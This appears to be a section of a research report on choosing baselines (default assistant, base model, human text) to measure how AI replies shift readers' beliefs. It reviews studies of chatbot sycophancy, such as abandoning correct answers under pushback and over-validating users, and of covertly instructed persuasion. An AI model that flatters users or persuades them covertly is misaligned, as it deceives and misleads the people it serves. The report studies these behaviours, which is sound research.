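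Instead of cards, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used a conversation with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic as its control. This keeps the medium the same and introduces no slanted arguments, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording because the control group also receives none of the facts.

### What an instruction adds

The default is the right control for measuring the effect of an operator's instruction. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, for instance, the two chatbots had the same system prompt, except that one was also encouraged to be more sycophantic.

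Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a control group used an unmodified version, while others used one with a covert instruction to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

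The covert instruction moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. Both groups had ordinary chats about work and money, so this figure measures only what the instruction added and excludes any effect the chats themselves had on people's views.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had occasion to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw it mentioned. Comparing written replies to the same question would have missed this, because everyone would have read the persuasive message. Participants rated the modified chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

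At the end of the study, some people who had used the unmodified chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues point out that this is about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. But the control conversation was about autumn, so the larger figure includes any effect of discussing basic income with a chatbot, even one not instructed to persuade. The study needed another group that discussed basic income with the ordinary assistant to isolate the effect of the persuasive instruction.

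### What the default does on its own

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Some then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The model either had instructions to hold one of the two positions or had no assigned position. A control group recorded their views without talking to an AI.

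The table's middle column shows the estimated shifts relative to the control group. The last column shows those shifts minus the shift for the model with no assigned position.

| Model's position | Shift from no AI | Shift from model with no position |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | −0.59 |
| None assigned | −0.37 | 0 |
| Too far | +0.38 | +0.75 |

Compared with no AI, the model that argued "not far enough" moved people more than twice as far as the one that argued "too far". Compared with the model that had no assigned position, the "too far" instruction had the larger effect. The standard errors are large enough that this reversal could be due to chance. It arises because the model with no position already moved people towards "not far enough", so the "not far enough" instruction pushed in the same direction as the default, while the "too far" instruction pushed against it.

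A company that wanted to know what each instruction changed would need the last column. Someone who wanted to know how GPT-4o affected its users would need the middle one, because the last column defines the default's influence as zero. That influence probably came at least partly from the model's arguments, which are content. Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and changes of opinion, but they judged 98.2% of the conversations with no assigned position to be sycophantic. That left few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison, so that condition alone could hardly have revealed an association.

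Default conversations can also change views on many other subjects. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, assigned 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six models about policy proposals or, as a control, about travel. The models were not told to persuade anyone, yet the policy discussions shifted opinions significantly more than the travel chats. About 44% of participants in the policy discussions said the model had changed their views.

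These changes may have been warranted. They tended to go in the same direction as changes in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens had read balanced material, questioned experts and debated the same proposals. The travel chats showed no such pattern. The comparison with the polls gave Hewitt and colleagues some evidence about whether the influence was desirable, which a default control could not have provided.

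They also found no overall difference between the six models' effects on opinions. A researcher who had used one company's default as the control for another's would have found almost no effect, although all six models were changing people's minds.

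## Is a base model a more neutral baseline?

Replacing one company's default with another's helps little if similar training gave both the same habits. A more radical option is to use the base model, whose replies no annotator or reward model has scored. If an assistant's compliments, bullet points and good wishes come from preference training, the base model's text should lack them. The base model also looks like a well-matched control, because the assistant is a further-trained version of it and most of the assistant's knowledge comes from it.

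A base model without those habits could still be far from neutral. It imitates its training text, and some of what people write about supplements is advertising. Given a question about magnesium, it might produce something like the plain note or the sales pitch, depending on what kind of page the question resembles. It is easier to check whether the model lacks the assistant's habits, because some developers publish a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of training.

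### Sycophancy at each stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkpoints of three open models on three benchmarks. In the rebuttal test, a model answers a maths or medical question, and a user then argues for a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is the share of correct answers that become incorrect. In the opinion test, a user describes their beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored those beliefs would agree with the user about 50% of the time. The social test uses requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts and statements with built-in assumptions. It measures how often replies comfort the user, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's premise.

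| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
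| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The social scores best support using a base model as the baseline. They rose from 41–53% in the base models to 74–87% in the final models, and nearly all of the increase came by the end of SFT. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The rebuttal scores count against using a base model, because all three base models gave up correct answers more often than the assistants made from them.

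Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. They point out that supervised fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. But other companies' assistants, which had been through preference training, wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning examples. Human preferences could therefore have shaped the models indirectly, through the replies the models learned to copy.

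The base models' social scores are also fragile because they cover only coherent replies, which made up 15–48% of the base models' replies, depending on the model and the type of question. When OLMo 3's base model answered requests for advice, 26% of all its replies comforted the user, compared with 47% of the coherent ones. This implies that only about 15% of the incoherent replies did. The increase from the base model to the final one is 62 points if all replies are counted and 41 points if only coherent ones are.

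The increase also doesn't extend to every part of the score. Coherent base model replies accepted the premise of a request for advice 91–94% of the time, compared with 82–96% for the final models. A researcher who used the base model as the baseline would detect the added comfort but find little or no increase in how often replies accept users' premises.

The base models' scores on one task were meaningless. The models judged whether the writer of a post was in the wrong, using posts whose writers Reddit users had blamed. SmolLM3's base model cleared the writer in 0.2% of cases and OLMo 3's in 99.7%. Yang and colleagues explain that each base model gave almost the same verdict whatever the post described.

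### How far a claim moves a model

It seems odd that models with no training in pleasing people should give in to rebuttals more often than assistants do. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a partial explanation. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". For each question they calculated how firmly the model held its own answer and how far the sentence moved it:

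> lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)
>
> push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

The suggested answer can become the model's top answer only if the push is at least as large as the original answer's lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested answer 20%, which is a lead of ln 3, or 1.1. An assistant gives them 97% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. A suggestion with a push of 2 changes the base model's answer but not the assistant's, although it reduces both leads by the same amount.

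Yao and colleagues found that post-training (all the training after the base model) made the lead of a model's preferred answer over the alternatives about two to twenty times larger. An assistant can therefore change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight. The larger lead also makes the assistant's wrong answers harder to correct.

All the base models moved towards claims in the prompt and ranked sources much as the assistants did. The researchers compared ten pairs of sentences, such as a claim by a professor and one by a stranger who is usually wrong, across four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the same sentence had the larger push in the base model and in its released version. Post-training mostly changed the size of the effect. In the base models, a professor's claim added about one unit of push to a bare mention of the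 option. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it added two to four units.

The results were very different when the user responded to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", giving no reason or alternative. Base models dropped at most 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of firmness, and almost none of their firmest ones. Released models typically dropped more than half of their less firm answers, and between 6% and 52% of the firmest fifth. This test covered only three base models because the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

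This distinction helps explain the rebuttal scores in the study by Yang and colleagues. Each rebuttal named a particular wrong answer, and half of them came before the question, so the test largely measured deference to a claim. Their prompt for base models also ended with the words "Revised Answer:", which invite a revision. The study had no neutral follow-up for comparison, so the scores can't show how often a model would have changed its answer anyway.

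### Why studies disagree about the cause

Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether base models are sycophantic. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that preference training neither added to this nor removed it. A year later the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of their opinion tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy, although later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. Other researchers challenged assistants in conversation and traced the behaviour to human preferences.

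Yao and colleagues argue that both camps were right about what they measured. Studies that put an opinion in the prompt found a tendency that came from pretraining, while studies that pushed back in conversation found one that came from later training. This explains much of the disagreement, but not the gap between Perez and nostalgebraist, who used the same kind of test on different models. In the opinion test by Yang and colleagues, the three base models agreed with users about 72% of the time, closer to what Perez found. Base models apparently differ, so "the base model" may not be a single baseline any more than "the default" is.

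Two studies can disagree about the same base model. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of misleading cue on five pairs of base models and assistants. In four pairs, the base model switched to the wrong answer 0.2–4% as many times as the assistant. Yao and colleagues, who also tested the Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models, found that base models switched more often than assistants when the prompt contained a claim.

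The scoring may explain part of this. Gupta and colleagues counted switches from correct answers and gave both versions the same prompts. A base model that got few questions right in that prompt format would have had few correct answers to switch from.

Preference training can also have a larger effect than the scores in the table suggest. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged OLMo 3 with lines such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after preference training. Yang and colleagues had measured an increase of only 3.3 points at the same step.

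Almost nothing in the preference data looked sycophantic, and only 11 examples, or 0.004%, had a user correcting a fact. But in nearly half of the data, the preferred replies came from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a small Qwen3 model that was far less sycophantic. Training on that half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's replies were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. In Tülu 3, whose developers chose the preferred replies differently, preference training slightly reduced sycophancy. The stage that adds sycophancy depends on the training recipe, so a researcher can't assume that a checkpoint from before preference training is free of it, or that one from after SFT already has all of it.

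*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) is the broadest study, covering 741 checkpoints from the training histories of 30 models. Huang and Cai gave each model a short moral story and a verdict it had supposedly already reached, then had a user disagree. They also subtracted the changes that followed a neutral remark, a control the rebuttal test lacked.

Most models yielded before post-training. Post-training changed the rate by a median of 11 percentage points, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. Unlike Yao and colleagues, Huang and Cai found that base models often yielded to bare challenges too. This may be because Huang and Cai's models had to defend a verdict the researchers had written, which could be easier to give up than their own answers.

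The researchers also looked at which questions each model yielded on. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed with the model's verdict, the probability that the assistant Hermes 3 would reverse it rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own assistant, built from the same Llama 3.1 base model, the probability rose only from 49% to 60%.

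Huang and Cai tried to predict which stories would make an assistant yield, beyond what they could predict from its behaviour without pressure. For six assistants that had been through SFT, data from the base model removed at most 15% of the remaining error. Data from the assistant's own preference-training checkpoint removed 85–98% when the user stated an opinion. A base model may therefore resemble an assistant on average but still be a poor guide to how training changed the assistant's answer about magnesium.

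### Whether base models write more like people

These tests mostly concern what a model asserts. The evidence on style comes from other studies, which seem at first to conflict. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, found that base models came closest to human writing. They gave each model the first 500 words of a published British text, let it continue, and compared the continuation with what the human author wrote next. The comparison used six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber derived from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. One dimension runs from involved to informational writing, and another measures overt persuasion.

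The continuations from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B were closest to the human ones, differing from them about as much as the second half of a human text differs from the first. Most assistants made the texts more informational and explicit. In one example, GPT-4.5 continued a memoir with many descriptive adjectives.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reports instead that base models depart from human style about as much as assistants do. Mahapatra compared how often 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appeared in model essays on 15 topics and in a large collection of mostly human text. On average, each feature appeared 12.4 times as often in essays by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B as in the collection, and 10.6 times as often in essays by the assistant version.

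That collection mixes every kind of document, and headings and phrases such as "in conclusion" are more common in essays than in most other text. Essays by people would differ from it too, so the ratios aren't evidence that a base model writes differently from a human essayist. Mahapatra also found no significant difference between base models and assistants in four pairs, but the average ratio rose in three of them, in one case from 8 to 105. With so few features and such erratic ratios, the test could easily miss a real difference.

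The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. Milička and colleagues showed that a base model can continue a style after seeing 500 words of it. Their assistants were also instructed to continue in the same manner, so the study didn't test the default style of either kind of model. Mahapatra's models received only an essay topic, which is closer to asking an assistant a question. In that study, the base models also produced headings and stock phrases.

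A small test in *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) likewise found 28 headings, bullet points and similar features in ten samples from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The samples also contained a few em dashes, which people associate with AI writing. The assistant version used no em dashes, so post-training can remove a habit as well as add one.

Even davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model that did well on the human-likeness benchmark, shifted significantly on three of the six dimensions, including overt persuasion. No study here measured how any of this text affects readers.

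### The prompt chooses the style

A base model has no default style in the sense used here, because it doesn't answer questions unless the text so far makes an answer the likely continuation. The researcher has to write that text. For the magnesium question, it could be any of these:

- "Question: Does magnesium help with sleep? Answer:"
- "Has anyone here tried magnesium for insomnia? 46 replies"
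- "Evidence summary: oral magnesium and sleep quality in adults"

The likely results are a short factual answer, a personal story and a cautious abstract. Suppose, generously, that all three had the same content and left readers' belief at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.57 respectively. If the assistant's default reply left it at 0.68, the reply's effect would be +0.08, −0.02 or +0.11, depending on which text was the baseline. The researcher would be choosing the baseline through the prompt, with less control over it than if they had written the message themselves.

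In practice the content would differ too. A base model might recall another trial or make one up. The main problem is getting a coherent reply that uses the model's knowledge, rather than a lack of knowledge. Yao and colleagues found that post-training changed accuracy by only a few points on three of their four sets of questions. A researcher could put the facts in the prompt and add a few examples of facts turned into messages, but the base model would then copy the style of the examples.

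Throwing away bad replies introduces the researcher's own preferences. A researcher who generates 16 continuations and keeps the one that reads best is doing best-of-N selection, with their own judgment in place of the reward model. Even a slight preference for warm or well-organised replies could then decide which text becomes the baseline, as with the compliment in the earlier example.

A suitable base model may also be unavailable. Milička and colleagues couldn't get usable Czech text from most of their base models, which repeated themselves or reverted to English. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't release the base models of these assistants, so a researcher would have to use another developer's, and the comparison would no longer hold the model constant.

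### Assistant text in pretraining data

Base models may also have learned from text written by assistants. Milička and colleagues compare davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value because it is free of radioactive contamination. They can't rule out that newer base models were trained on other models' output.

Some developers have disclosed using AI assistants to prepare a base model's pretraining data. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen2.5's developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its data and write some of it. Qwen2.5 was the exception among the five base models they tested, following misleading cues about one and a half times as often as its assistant version. Gupta and colleagues suggest a connection but could not test it.

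OLMo 3's developers added data containing instructions during *mid-training*, a late phase of pretraining that comes before SFT. Huang and Cai found that before mid-training, a user's contrary opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to reverse its verdict. Only 2,000 steps into mid-training, the figure was 59 points. Other things changed at the same time, so the instructions may not be the cause. Another model, Apertus, also had instruction-style text in its pretraining data, yet a user's opinion had little effect on it until SFT. Whatever the cause, the OLMo 3 checkpoint that researchers download as the "base model" comes from after this increase.

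Something like the assistant's character may exist in base models even without such data. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three assistants as they played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and as they answered as themselves. The average difference between the two sets of recordings is a direction in the model's internal activity, which they called the Assistant Axis. Pushing an assistant's activity away from its usual end of the axis made it more likely to adopt another identity.

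They then took the axis from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models while those models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the assistant end produced more descriptions of therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and more words such as "friendly" and "kind". Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

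In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that directions in the model's activations for traits such as evil and sycophancy formed within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining. The same directions could still be used to steer the finished assistant.

Neither study shows that a base model behaves like an assistant when left alone. Lu and colleagues had to push theirs toward assistant behavior, and a model can have a direction for sycophancy yet seldom flatter anyone. But the prompts a researcher needs may partly push the model that way too. A question followed by "Answer:" suggests a helpful, well-informed writer, and the base model may already associate such a writer with some of the assistant's warmth.

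Using a checkpoint from earlier in training would avoid the instruction data but make the model harder to use. Huang and Cai found that the last OLMo 3 checkpoint before mid-training reversed its supposed verdict 46% of the time after a remark that applied no pressure, close to the 50% expected from choosing between the two verdicts at random.

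## Is human-written text a more neutral baseline?

People write coherent answers without special prompting, and no reward model scores their work before others read it. Chatbots also often replace human writing, so it is a natural standard for judging them. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison. In the experiment, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two events. In the Seattle General Strike of 1919, 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. In the Third World Liberation Front protests, which began in 1968, students campaigned for courses on the history and culture of ethnic minorities, and universities set up ethnic studies departments as a result.

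Each participant read both accounts from one source. One group read Wikipedia, another read GPT-4o's default summaries, and the other two read GPT-4o summaries with a liberal or a conservative framing. To produce each framing, the researchers first gave the model survey answers typical of that ideology. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The last column of the table subtracts the default's average instead of Wikipedia's.

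| Summary | Average opinion | Shift from Wikipedia | Shift from default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Default GPT-4o | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.21 |

The default summaries left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did, by 0.14 standard deviations. The liberal framing looks nearly twice as strong as the conservative one when Wikipedia is the baseline, but half as strong when the default is. This reversal could be due to chance, because the gaps in strength are only 0.09 and 0.11, and their standard error is roughly 0.08 with about 480 people in each group.

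The four averages also can't show which source was neutral. The midpoint between the two deliberate framings is about 3.52, and Wikipedia and the default are almost equally far from it, on opposite sides.

The default's effect is the least certain of the three. It was statistically significant across all participants, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a Bayesian analysis also gave moderate support for no effect in each political group. The participants who read the default text may have happened to include a few more liberals than those who read the Wikipedia text, which would raise their average without any influence from the text. The liberal framing, by contrast, moved all three political groups by 0.18 to 0.21 points. The conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives.

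The experiment covered one model and two events, both protests associated with the political left. The researchers also steered the default summaries somewhat by telling GPT-4o that it was a historian and teacher. Without that role, GPT-4o still tended to write summaries with a liberal framing, and it did the same for many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. Those extra tests did not measure the summaries' effect on readers.

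### What makes Wikipedia a standard?

Wikipedia's claim to neutrality is based on its editorial process. Its policy requires articles to represent the significant views in reliable published sources fairly, in proportion and without bias, and people who think a passage doesn't meet this standard can rewrite it. An assistant's reply goes directly to one reader, before anyone who disagrees can edit it.

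How neutral a Wikipedia article is depends on who edits it. Articles that many people with opposing views have edited tend to be at least as neutral as comparable sources, while articles with few or like-minded editors are more likely to reflect their editors' bias. The Croatian edition is an extreme case. In 2014, fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits a month to it. In 2021, an investigation by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, concluded that far-right activists had spread disinformation there, including Holocaust revisionism. The English edition has far more editors, but an article about a 1919 strike probably attracts fewer of them than one about a presidential election.

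In *Generating the Past* (2025), Karell, Shu and colleagues describe using the latest versions of the articles, because heavily revised articles tend to be more neutral and authoritative. They lightly edited each one to match the length of the AI summaries, so the baseline also reflects their choices about what to cut.

Karell and colleagues write that no source, including Wikipedia, can be unbiased, and that they chose Wikipedia because people consult it when they look up history. Wikipedia is a neutral baseline only in the sense that it is the usual source. The shift of 0.10 therefore estimates what changes when somebody reads ChatGPT instead of Wikipedia, which is worth knowing even if neither is the right standard. The usual source may also be changing, since Wikipedia has reported a substantial drop in traffic and blamed generative AI.

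The Wikipedia text was also harder to learn from. In the same experiment, people who read the default summaries scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on factual questions, more than three times the effect on opinion. Karell and colleagues found a gap of the same size in a smaller experiment with 193 people, which compared ChatGPT with a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. The AI summaries had shorter sentences than the Wikipedia articles and scored better on two standard measures of readability.

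This makes human text harder to use as a neutral baseline. If a clearer text helps readers take in the evidence, some of its effect on their beliefs is warranted, but comparing it with a denser text would count the whole effect as influence. Better recall can't explain which way opinions moved in this experiment, though, because the liberal and conservative summaries both improved recall but moved opinions in opposite directions.

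### Human answers as a measure of sycophancy

Some researchers build human writing into the score itself. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, introduce the benchmark behind the social test that Yang and colleagues ran on training checkpoints. It measures how far a reply protects a user's *face*, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that people try to maintain in front of others. For a set of questions P, a model's score on one behaviour is

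> S = (1/|P|) × Σ [s_model(p) − s_human(p)]

where s is 1 if the reply to question p shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. GPT-4o makes that judgement for both the model's reply and the human one. A score of zero means that the model shows the behaviour exactly as often as people do. The table gives average results for 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice.

| Behaviour | Human answers | Models | Score (points) |
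|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or views | 22% | 72% | +50 |
| Avoids direct guidance | 21% | 84% | +63 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 60% | 88% | +28 |

Cheng and colleagues found that assistants affirm users' actions about 50 points more often than people do, based on human answers from the same collection. Yang and colleagues scored the human answers again with the same judge and got 19%, 19% and 63%, so the human rates are stable to within a few points.

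Human answers vary much more across types of question. On posts whose writers Reddit users had blamed, Yang and colleagues found that only 7% of human answers were validating and 4% were indirect. The models' average validation score on these posts is again +50, which implies that they validated about 57% of the writers, compared with 72% of the people who asked for advice. The score doesn't reflect this drop because the human commenters' validation rate fell by about the same amount.

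Another set of 3,777 statements with doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", had no human answers, so Cheng and colleagues set the human rate at 50%. Models accepted the assumption in 86% of cases, which gives a score of +36, or +86 if the right rate is zero. The researchers report both versions and let readers choose based on how they think a model ought to behave. They call the crowd's answers a "pragmatic baseline" and treat ideal behaviour as an open question.

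### Politeness, bluntness and good advice

The human answers in the benchmark can be very direct. A married 32-year-old woman with a baby asked how to be more confident when making friends. The human answer recommended a mother-and-baby group, while DeepSeek's model began by assuring her that her feelings were completely normal. Another person wrote that their boyfriend had started vaping and seemed to be lying. The human answer was to end the relationship, while GPT-4o suggested open communication and professional help.

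The first human answer is probably more useful than the reassurance. The second is harder to judge, because the commenter knew only one side of the story and would not have to live with the result. The collection also includes a message from someone who writes that they no longer want to live. Acknowledging this person's distress would count as validating and would raise the model's score if the human answer had not done the same. Matching the human rate would be a poor goal in that case.

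Bluntness can also distort what people believe or do. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the benchmark, cites research in which people were more likely to take advice when it was polite. If the baseline is a blunt reply that puts someone off good advice, a polite version that persuades them to follow the advice would look like undue influence.

People may also be more accommodating in conversation than forum comments suggest. *Do we advise as one likes?* (Luo, Zhang and Pan, 2025) describes an "alignment bias", a tendency to recommend the option the other person already favours. In one example, someone choosing between a red tie and a black one leans towards the red, and their friend recommends it despite preferring the black. An assistant that always gave its own view would be less human because it would be less agreeable than this friend.

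Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that arguing is the norm on Reddit, and they collected a different human baseline. Participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice in a live chat with either GPT-5.5 or another participant, and others decided without discussing it.

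The human advisers affirmed what the other person planned to do in 47% of conversations, and GPT-5.5 did so in 87%. In the earlier comparison with mostly Reddit answers, the figures were 39% and about 87%. The two studies used different topics and counted affirmation differently, so their results are only roughly comparable, but the similarity suggests that an argumentative forum is not the main reason for the gap. The human advisers in the live chats challenged the plan in only 3% of conversations, and in about half they neither affirmed nor opposed it.

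One test in *ELEPHANT* doesn't need a human rate for comparison. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had sided with the writer, had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's point of view, and asked models for a verdict on both versions. On average, models cleared both people in 48% of the conflicts. If the two versions describe the same facts, a consistent moral view that differs from Reddit's can't explain this result. But a retelling may leave out some of what made the other person look bad, in which case clearing both could be reasonable. The test is also less informative about presentation, since a kind reply could comfort both people and still say who was wrong.

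### What human texts are selected for

"Human" covers texts with very different origins. The following are the main ones in these studies:

| Human text | How it reached the study | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | Volunteers revised them under a neutrality policy | Readers recalled fewer facts than with AI summaries |
| Experts' blog post | A university project on labour and civil rights history wrote it | Readers recalled fewer facts than with an AI summary |
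| Top forum comments | Other users voted for them | Few validated the person asking |
| Live chats with strangers | People signed up for a paid study | Advisers wrote 65 words per conversation on average |

Almost 99% of the human baseline in *ELEPHANT* comes from Reddit. Of its 3,027 answers, 1,847 came from a community for practical tips, 983 from one about relationships and 158 from a general advice forum. The other 39 came from newspaper-style advice columns. Cheng and colleagues note that Reddit users are strangers to the people they advise and may not represent anybody else. Critics have accused the Reddit forum that judges personal conflicts of being too harsh, while other work found that it finds a disproportionate share of posters not at fault.

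A top-voted comment is also chosen by best-of-N selection, with onlookers' votes in place of a reward model's scores. If voters slightly prefer witty put-downs, one is likely to win whenever a thread contains any, even if most comments are mild. Voters also have less reason to reward flattery than chatbot users rating answers to their own questions, and they may enjoy a sharp reply. This may partly explain why top comments so rarely validate people, and it would make them a poor sample of what people ordinarily say to each other.

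Votes can favour types of evidence as well as tone. The top comments that Poungpeth and colleagues collected appealed more to negative emotion than default AI replies did, and relied on testimony from non-experts 7.8 points more often. Some of the comments also used threats, which never appeared in the AI replies.

Testimony about magnesium could be seriously misleading. Suppose 100 people try it, and 30 sleep better while 70 notice nothing. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second post about it, the thread has 15 successes and seven disappointments, so about 68% of the comments report success. Yet magnesium seemed to help only 30% of the people who tried it, and some of those 30 would have slept better anyway. A default reply that accurately described the trial would look discouraging compared with this human baseline.

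Treating human text as neutral would also make the most human-like assistant the most neutral one. Poungpeth and colleagues measured how closely each model's mix of persuasive techniques resembled the mix in the comments. On one measure, Qwen3 came closest, probably because its encouraging style partly overlaps with the way people write on Reddit, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was furthest. On a second measure, Claude Sonnet 4 came closest. A close match on either measure isn't evidence that a model has less undue effect on its readers.

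### When the texts don't match

A comparison of wording needs two texts with the same content, and human and AI texts on the same subject seldom have it. Write c_A and p_A for the content and presentation of the AI message, and c_H and p_H for those of the human one. The difference between their effects has two parts:

> b(c_A, p_A) − b(c_H, p_H) = [b(c_A, p_A) − b(c_A, p_H)] + [b(c_A, p_H) − b(c_H, p_H)]

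The first bracket is the effect of the AI's presentation, and the second is the effect of its content. An experiment that compares the two original texts measures only the total, which was 0.10 points on the opinion scale in the study by Shu and colleagues. That total could have come entirely from presentation, entirely from content, or from opposing effects, such as +0.15 from content and −0.05 from presentation. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed some participants to read the AI's content in Wikipedia's style.

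For each event, Karell and colleagues chose three factual questions that a reader could answer from any of the four versions, so the texts shared some facts. The rest of the content could still differ. One accurate summary might devote a paragraph to the strikers' grievances, while another devotes it to the disruption they caused. Shu and colleagues treat such differences in emphasis as part of framing, but under this report's definitions the choice of facts is content.

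Length is just as hard to match. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote 525 words per conversation, about eight times as many as the human advisers, who wrote 65. As with the Reddit comments, length could plausibly explain the whole gap in affirmation. If each stretch of 65 words independently had a 47% chance of containing an affirmation, a conversation only 3.2 times as long would contain at least one 87% of the time. The model also gave more facts about the charity and explained its recommendations far more often, so much of the extra length was content.

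GPT-5.5 and the human advisers gave similar advice. When they suggested an amount to donate, the average was £36.70 for GPT-5.5 and £35.90 for people. Participants still rated the model as much more trustworthy and convincing, by about 0.9 standard deviations. They donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no conversation. These differences were not statistically significant, but the true differences could still be several pounds. So a large gap in style between an assistant and a human baseline is weak evidence of a large effect on what people do.

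Researchers can edit one text to match the other, as Karell and colleagues did with Wikipedia, but each edit makes the text less typical of its source. If they cut an assistant's reply to 65 words or pad a forum comment to 525, the result is no longer what the assistant writes by default or what people write on the forum.

### Human writing after chatbots

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people have used assistants to draft and edit a growing amount of text. Words that assistants overuse, such as "delve", have become much more common in scientific abstracts. A baseline built from recent human writing may therefore include some of the assistants' default style.

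Assistant-written text in a supposedly human baseline makes the assistant's default style look more neutral than it is. Suppose the assistant's default reply leaves readers' belief in magnesium at 0.68, and purely human text with the same content leaves it at 0.60. If an assistant wrote a quarter of the baseline texts in its default style, the baseline average rises to 0.62, and the measured effect of the default falls from 0.08 to 0.06. The assistant would then pass under the earlier rule that flags shifts of more than 0.07, although neither its replies nor their effect on readers had changed. In general, if a share q of the baseline texts comes from the assistant, the measured effect is (1 − q) times the true one.

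People who copy the assistant's habits without using it would shrink the gap in the same way, and no software for detecting AI text could correct for that. Live conversation doesn't remove the doubt either. Maier and colleagues promised participants in their experiment that there was no deception, but only 64% of those who received human advice believed they had talked to a person. The main results were the same among participants who believed it.

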